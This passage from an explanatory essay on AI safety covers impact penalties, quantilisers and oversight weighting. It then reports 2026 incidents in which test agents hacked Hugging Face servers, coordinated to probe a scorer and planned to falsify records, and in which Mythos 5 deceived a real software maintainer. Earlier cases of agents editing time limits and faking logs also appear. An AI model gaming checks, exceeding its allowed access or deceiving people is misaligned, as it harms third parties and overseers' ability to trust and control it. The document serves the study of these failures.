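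The guarantee depends on the list, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trustworthy one would come from and how to estimate the harm its actions do. Biologists have counted fish for a long time, so their habits are a reasonable guide. For a question that nobody has studied, there are no habits to copy, and the most valuable experiment might be one that no biologist would think of. Without a human list, most of the protection disappears. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules for a tendency to seek power, including quantilisers with a list that gives every option the same weight.

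Somebody also has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve the results while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the fish example, lowering q from 10% to 1% improves the counts and raises the chance of poison from 0.1% to 1%. At 0.01%, the AI is certain to use poison.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and the paper argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where this happens. It concludes that AI systems need a limit on how hard they optimise. But if nobody can locate that point, nobody can be sure that a particular limit will stop a system before it gets there.

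The guarantee also covers only one choice, while research involves many. If the AI makes a new plan every day, each with a one in 1,000 chance of using poison, it has a 63% chance of using poison at least once within 1,000 days. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilisers to behave poorly in repeated games.

The limit might not last, either. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantiliser has no special reason to keep the method when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will seldom hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so counts as bizarre in the list of actions it draws from. That makes a handover rare but gives the AI no reason to avoid one.

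### Charging for damage

An impact penalty discourages damage without requiring anyone to list every kind of damage. The agent's score becomes its task score minus a weight times some measure of how much it has changed things. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer this to a ban on irreversible actions because some tasks require such actions. An agent carrying a box across a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With the right weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from the shortcut, and the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

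Their measure, relative reachability, counts the futures that an action closes off:

impact = (1/N) · Σₛ max( R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0 )

Here c is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline state it is compared with. N is the number of possible states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose the AI's model of the lake has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If poisoning the bay makes the five states with trout unreachable, its impact is 5/10, or 0.5. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so after killing one fish the AI would have no reason to spare the rest.

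Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

score(a) = R(a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(wait) ]

R(a) is the task reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve on extra goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(wait) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The weight λ determines how much the difference between Qᵢ(a) and Qᵢ(wait) matters. Turner and colleagues suggest thinking of λ as the designer's estimate of how wrong the task reward might be.

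Suppose the lake AI has three extra goals and can choose between a destructive test with poison and a slow one with nets.

| Extra goal | Wait | Destructive test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of trout | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water fit for swimming | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| A boat in working order | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The destructive test changes the values by a total of 15, and the slow test by 3. Dividing each by 30, the total for waiting, gives impacts of 0.5 and 0.1. If the destructive test has a task score of 1.0 and the slow test 0.8, an impact weight of 1 gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the AI uses the nets. A weight of 0.25 gives 0.875 and 0.775, so the AI uses the poison.

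The two tests tie at a weight of 0.5. Above 8, even the slow test scores less than waiting, and the AI does nothing. Any weight between 0.5 and 8 therefore makes the AI choose the nets, but this range is wide only because the destructive test is just slightly more informative. If the destructive test had a task score of 5, no weight would make the AI choose the nets. As the weight rose, the AI would switch directly from poisoning the bay to doing nothing, because the slow test would stop being worthwhile before the destructive one did.

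### Compared with what?

An impact penalty needs a baseline, and a bad choice can cause new harm. The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. But other people and nature also change the world, and the agent is penalized for those changes unless it prevents them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would be an irreversible loss compared with the start, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. At the lake, the AI would have a reason to stop people fishing.

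Another possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive for the AI to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose the authority rewards the AI for stopping an algal bloom that would have killed the trout. In the baseline the trout are dead, so the living trout count as the AI's impact. Once it has collected its reward, it could reduce the penalty by letting them die.

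Both groups end up comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change. This comparison alone misses delayed effects, because a vase is still intact just after someone puts it on a conveyor belt that will drop it. The remedy is to predict what would follow from each choice if the agent did nothing afterwards, and compare the predictions.

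Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a remaining flaw with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The lake AI could likewise cause lesser damage without penalty whenever its boat was drifting towards the dam.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling its off switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not count this gain.

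### Results in small worlds

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues ran each version 20 times and scored it from 0, for the unwanted behaviour, to 1. In the box world, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner where nobody can get it out. An agent with no penalty scored 0 there, while agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1. In the sushi world, however, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and both penalties scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. Both did well in all three main worlds when each action was compared with doing nothing at that step.

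Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent behaved well in two, an agent using relative reachability in three, and an agent using their full method in all five. They believe that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. They generated their method's extra goals at random, usually 30 at a time, though five were enough. Nobody had told the agent that crates, people or vases mattered, but the random goals protected them because damage to the surroundings tends to make many different goals harder to reach.

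The full method had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error passed four worlds but disabled its off switch in the fifth. With a weight above 1, it never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and made every extra goal unreachable, which counted as the largest possible impact.

SafeLife, a 2019 test by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is set in a larger world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It measures whether an agent destroys patterns it did not need to touch. Turner's group later found that giving the agent one randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many of these side effects while it still did its task. This was an advance on tests in worlds of only a few squares, but SafeLife is still a simulation with fixed rules.

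### Language-model agents

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents, which can read an instruction to be careful, still need a numerical penalty. Nine models drove tractors in a farming game to harvest corn while animals kept getting in the way. Hitting a rock lost 10 units of fuel, while driving over an animal lost none. Swerving usually used 2 units from a supply of about 200, which never ran out.

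Every model avoided almost all the rocks. When the instructions said that the score included moral conduct, five of the six models that reason before acting drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that instruction, all six drove over more than 84%. Adding four points about how the tractor worked weakened the moral instruction, raising the share of animals driven over from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

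The prompt told the models that flattening animals carried no penalty, which may have sounded like permission. Even so, the models reliably avoided penalized damage, and most of them avoided unpenalized damage only when the instructions asked for moral behaviour. This supports including penalties for damage in the score.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner's penalty to language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action that the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe alternative. The weight adjusts itself after each step:

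new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, the weight rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one, so nine harmless steps cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, whatever situations the agent meets. They assume that a harmless alternative always exists and that a high enough weight makes the agent choose it.

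One test of this approach used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, an unrestrained agent made such choices in 21.5% of its steps and earned 54.0 points. With a target rate of 15%, it made them in 12.7% of its steps and earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the points fell to 39.5. In a separate coding test, the overseers also kept the rate of deliberately flawed work from a stronger model close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems than it did without the overseers.

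Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes. It controls an average and increases the weight only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when the harm is muddy water, which clears in a day. But with a tolerance of 5%, the AI could poison the bay on its first day and still meet its target by the end of the month.

Kovalenko and Redchych use labels instead of a penalty. Each tool in their simulated office declares whether it only computes, reads, writes or does something irreversible, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible. They class sending an email as irreversible because the recipient will have read it. Training on these tools raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar tasks. In an unfamiliar online shop, the rate rose from 74% to 83%, but the habit of asking first carried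 over only partly. Models that never saw the labels had learned to ask before using particular tools by name, which gives little protection when an agent keeps acquiring new tools.

### When the task is to learn

In software, reading is clearly separate from writing, since reading a calendar doesn't change it. Experiments on a lake can rarely separate the two. A net used to measure the fish population also kills some of the fish. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid the net, while a rule that allowed all measurement would allow poisoning the lake to count its fish. Somebody who knows the lake has to decide how much disturbance to accept for each measurement.

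The penalty on gains in ability also discourages learning, because learning makes an agent more able. Suppose the lake AI could survey the lake by sonar, which scores 0.8 and harms nothing. The survey would also reveal where the trout spawn, and with that knowledge the AI could raise the value for "plenty of trout" from 10 to 25. The change is 15, so the sonar has an impact of 0.5, the same as the poison. With a weight of 1, the sonar scores 0.3 after the penalty and the nets score 0.7. The AI would therefore use the nets, which kill fish, because the penalty counts the knowledge gained from the sonar as impact.

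Penalising only losses would fix this, but it would also remove the penalty for disabling the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can get in the way of desirable changes. Neither they nor Turner and colleagues discuss an agent whose task is to learn, and in their definitions the conflict hardly arises. The agent can see the whole state of its world, and Qᵢ is the best that could be achieved from there, whether or not the agent has worked out how. Under those definitions, the sonar survey doesn't change Qᵢ. But the lake AI can't calculate Qᵢ and has only its own estimate, which changes whenever it learns something.

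The agents in their experiments also did most of their learning before the penalty could protect anything. Turner's agents acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes, and the paper's stated concern is their final behaviour. A lake AI trained this way on the real lake would have tried the poison many times during the random episodes. Mentee avoids this by leaving exploration to a human mentor, who already knows about poison. Krakovna's agent counted any state it had not yet encountered as unreachable, so a lake AI that did the same could wipe out a mussel it hadn't discovered and incur no penalty.

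Osogami argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple worlds because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings, and says there has been little research on what to do when the agent can't. A knowledge-seeking agent never can, since it would have nothing to learn about a world it could observe completely.

Overman and Bayati's version avoids part of the problem. Its penalty depends on how the overseers judge an action, not on what the agent could achieve afterwards, so a sonar survey they considered as harmless as waiting would add no penalty. But the overseers would miss any danger they didn't understand, including one the AI had only just discovered.

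A penalty on each action doesn't provide a stopping point, either. Suppose each night's netting adds 0.01 to the task score and kills one fish in a thousand, for an impact of 0.001. With a penalty weight of 1, netting is worthwhile every night. Each night's impact is measured against the lake as the previous night left it, so no penalty reflects the total loss. If the fish didn't breed, fewer than 3% would be left after ten years.

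Fishery managers already set a catch quota for each season. A quota is a budget counted in fish instead of hours or dollars, and it would make the AI stop fishing even if it had more to learn. But to set the quota, someone must already know which fish are in the lake and how many can be taken sustainably, which is what the AI is trying to find out.

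## What AI agents looking for answers have done in practice

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI published the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit like this constrains an agent only if the agent can't change it. In another run, the system wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in. It also once filled almost a terabyte of storage by saving a copy of the model it was training after every step.

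The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana and researchers at the University of British Columbia published in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on programming tests. Some versions falsely claimed to have run checks on their work and wrote fake logs to match. The researchers had the system work on fixing this, and scored each version by whether a detector found false claims. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the detector looked for.

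This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It is older than language models. About ten years ago, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to hit the same few targets over and over instead of finishing the course. All these systems caused problems only for the people running them. In the summer of 2026, more capable agents did the same kind of thing on other people's computers.

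### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests how well an AI can hack. In each task, the agent gets a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions forbid any other route. OpenAI runs the test to find out which safeguards a new model needs, so it turns some of the usual ones off.

Some of the tasks probably have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

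*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 of their records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

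Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some able to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on this improvised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

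Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. Some of them then read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to pass the check they expected, including ways to falsify the records of their own work.

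Part of that search led to Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of earlier attempts at the test. They broke in on July 11, and about 700 agents joined the intrusion. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They found nothing that helped them with the scorer. Many agents stopped running early on July 12, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores.

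On July 4, before this run of the test began, heavy traffic from agents had also brought down the service that supplies OpenAI's agents with software. The outage was clearly a side effect, because it didn't help any agent. Agents had been using the service to exchange messages since May, and the repair erased those messages.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says attempts to cheat by looking up solutions were a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that trying to learn how the scorer worked was a bigger driver. They had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Most agents gave several reasons.

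| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it directly | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or credentials for general use | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned it work | 25 |
| To get the program it was attacking reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

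When GPT-5.6 Sol had to name one main reason for each agent's behavior, it classified about 60% as seeking the scorer and 30% as seeking solutions or records. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail, and an agent could have wanted the same record for either purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

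The two accounts are more similar than they sound, since OpenAI also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they thought the scorer required. But the difference affects whether an agent ever stops. An agent that wants a solution can stop when it has one, but many of these agents had their answers on the first night and kept going because they weren't sure the answers would count. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips behaves similarly, although its doubts are tiny and the agents' doubts were reasonable, given what they had read. If OpenAI had told them how it scored the test, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, though many would presumably have submitted flags they hadn't earned.

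One agent did abandon an ambitious experiment on the scorer, which it had planned to run when it handed in its work. It dropped the plan minutes before the end because it was already more than 90% sure of what it needed to know and put the risk of ruining its own task at more than 10%. Diminishing returns are meant to work this way, but they worked here because the experiment endangered the agent's own score, which damage to Hugging Face did not.

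### Agents that left their own tasks

The agent that first asked for help gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The coordinator also picked up from the notes the mistaken belief that the scorer was strict, much as models in the simulated fund continued from the records of a model that had drifted.

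Some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. To learn how the scorer behaved, or whether a program would restart after a crash, an agent had to try something that would probably ruin its own run. Agents with little budget left volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but other agents urged it on, and it reasoned that its prospects were "already near zero". Many agents believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early.

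This was goal drift by the definition used in laboratory studies of language-model agents. OpenAI quotes an agent noting that its task was originally a hacking challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The lake AI that buys computing time when no question requires it has drifted in the same direction. It isn't clear how deep the change went, because everything happened within single runs and many of the agents still expected the shared projects to produce a method for completing their own tasks.

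Unlike in the fund experiments, the pressure came from other agents. One agent planned to run its code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused when it recognised that its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to take on work from other agents through an official channel, and thinks the habit spread to improvised channels. The habit makes agents quicker in ordinary use, but here it led one to treat a peer's message as permission.

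### Agents that refused

A few agents objected to what others were doing or limited their own actions. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it clearly unethical and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from someone else's account and asked the others for consent, one vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data.

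Refusals like these rarely changed the outcome. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many that had noted it was out of bounds. In all the records, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to report and didn't look for one.

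These figures cover only agents that had found the message board. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never did, so the figures can't be used to estimate how an average agent would behave. They do show that copies of the same model, on the same kind of task, behaved differently after reading different messages.

### The UK government's test

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. In 122 runs, AISI had seven models try to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine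 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 treated a real open-source software project as part of the exercise. It offered the project malicious code, researched the maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, stopped every run within about an hour, and found no evidence of harm. Obsolete's newsletter article *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it rejected one method early on because real-world harm was "completely off the table" but later concluded that the consequences were real and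 continued.

Mythos 5 often stated that the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise. If it really believed that, the incident would be closer to a plain error. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested for AISI whether it did. They put the model back at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code and gave it a summary of its work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nobody was at risk.

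After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi's group also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but any human programmer who uses such an assistant might have one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all leading to the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. The group calls this motivated reasoning. Honest mistakes would presumably have sometimes led to the opposite conclusion.

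Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in many cases where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected more often that someone was testing its conduct. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic also ran replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Both groups started their replays from the record of a run that had already gone wrong, so their percentages measure how models continue such a run, not how often runs go wrong in the first place. AISI's original 122 runs are better evidence for that, though only for one kind of task under unusually permissive conditions.

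Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning finds a justification for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic thought its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the UK case immediately. It also said the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking tests.

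### Why the agents did it

Much of this looks like what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Nobody asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents weren't hostile to the company. They collected access, credentials and allies because these help with almost any task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI likewise says that nobody instructed its agent to deceive people and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

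But the prediction is about agents that protect their own goals, and dozens of these agents gave up theirs. An agent whose final goal was to pass its own task would have no reason to crash its own run to help strangers. If it believed it had already failed, it would have little to lose by crashing the run, but it still wouldn't have a motive. The agents also often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Habits learned in training explain this behavior more easily than careful planning does.

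OpenAI found such habits when it reviewed its training records. One agent, asked to recreate software that it could test but not see, found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, though the page had no control for that. It took over the computer it was running on, changed the time, and also earned a reward. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment and serious cases of agents sharing data without permission both became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

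The UK runs support the same conclusion. Given the same kind of challenge and the same freedom, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, while five other models never did. Mythos 5 may have been better at finding ways to misbehave. However, when UK AISI analysed attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, it found that every model cheated some of the time and that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more. It concluded that training methods largely determine how much a model cheats.

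None of this proves that training caused the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. By the time of the investigation, OpenAI's researchers could no longer run the research model, and neither could Wijk and colleagues, so nobody could retrain it without those rewards to see whether it still looked for help.

The organisations running the tests also made mistakes. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided to let continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several more missed signals. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In four other incidents that Anthropic reviewed, an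 outside company had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees the same fault in all these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The best evidence that a model's set-up affects its behaviour comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. It measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, first with the bare instructions used for research models and then with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. The commercial set-up could reduce the rate of attempts more than 100-fold. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. If they hold up, most customers are using something far safer than the system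 that attacked Hugging Face, and the commercial version would be the better choice for the lake authority.

A hundredfold drop is less reassuring when there are very many agents. Suppose that one agent in 20 would try to get out under the bare instructions, and one in 2,000 under the commercial ones. Among 20,000 agents with the commercial instructions, ten would still try. A single request for help started the July message board, and some of the agents that joined it hadn't set out to misbehave.

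Faulty tests explain how the agents reached other people's computers much better than they explain why agents went ahead with attacks they had recognised as out of bounds. In the UK, some runs went wrong even though the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Agents can also meet impossible tasks outside tests. If every sensor near the beach has failed, the lake AI can't find out whether the water is safe today, and it needs to be able to say so. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which would address both the habit of going ahead and the circumstances that bring it out. Improving the tests alone would hide that habit until an agent met an impossible task somewhere else.

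### Passing a test and wanting to know

These agents spent most of their time gathering information, but they did so to pass their test. The coordinator on the message board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the agents it had sent there found no connection to the test. Other activity also declined, partly because the agents found nothing about the scorer. By then, the group had access to private code and databases that none of them had seen before. KL-KSA, an idealized agent that values only information, would have had good reason to keep reading them.

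The incidents therefore can't show how an agent whose final goal is knowledge would treat people, or whether it would find them interesting enough to spare. Mythos 5 did study the software project's maintainers closely, and it used what it learned to deceive one of them. It showed interest in them without care, but only as a means to another goal, while Musk's argument is about an AI that is curious about people as an end in itself.

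These cases bear more directly on the claim that wanting an answer is a harmless goal than on the risks of open-ended learning. Each agent had one narrow question with a correct answer a few words long, and its run would have ended once it passed. An agent told to learn all it can has no test that would complete its task.
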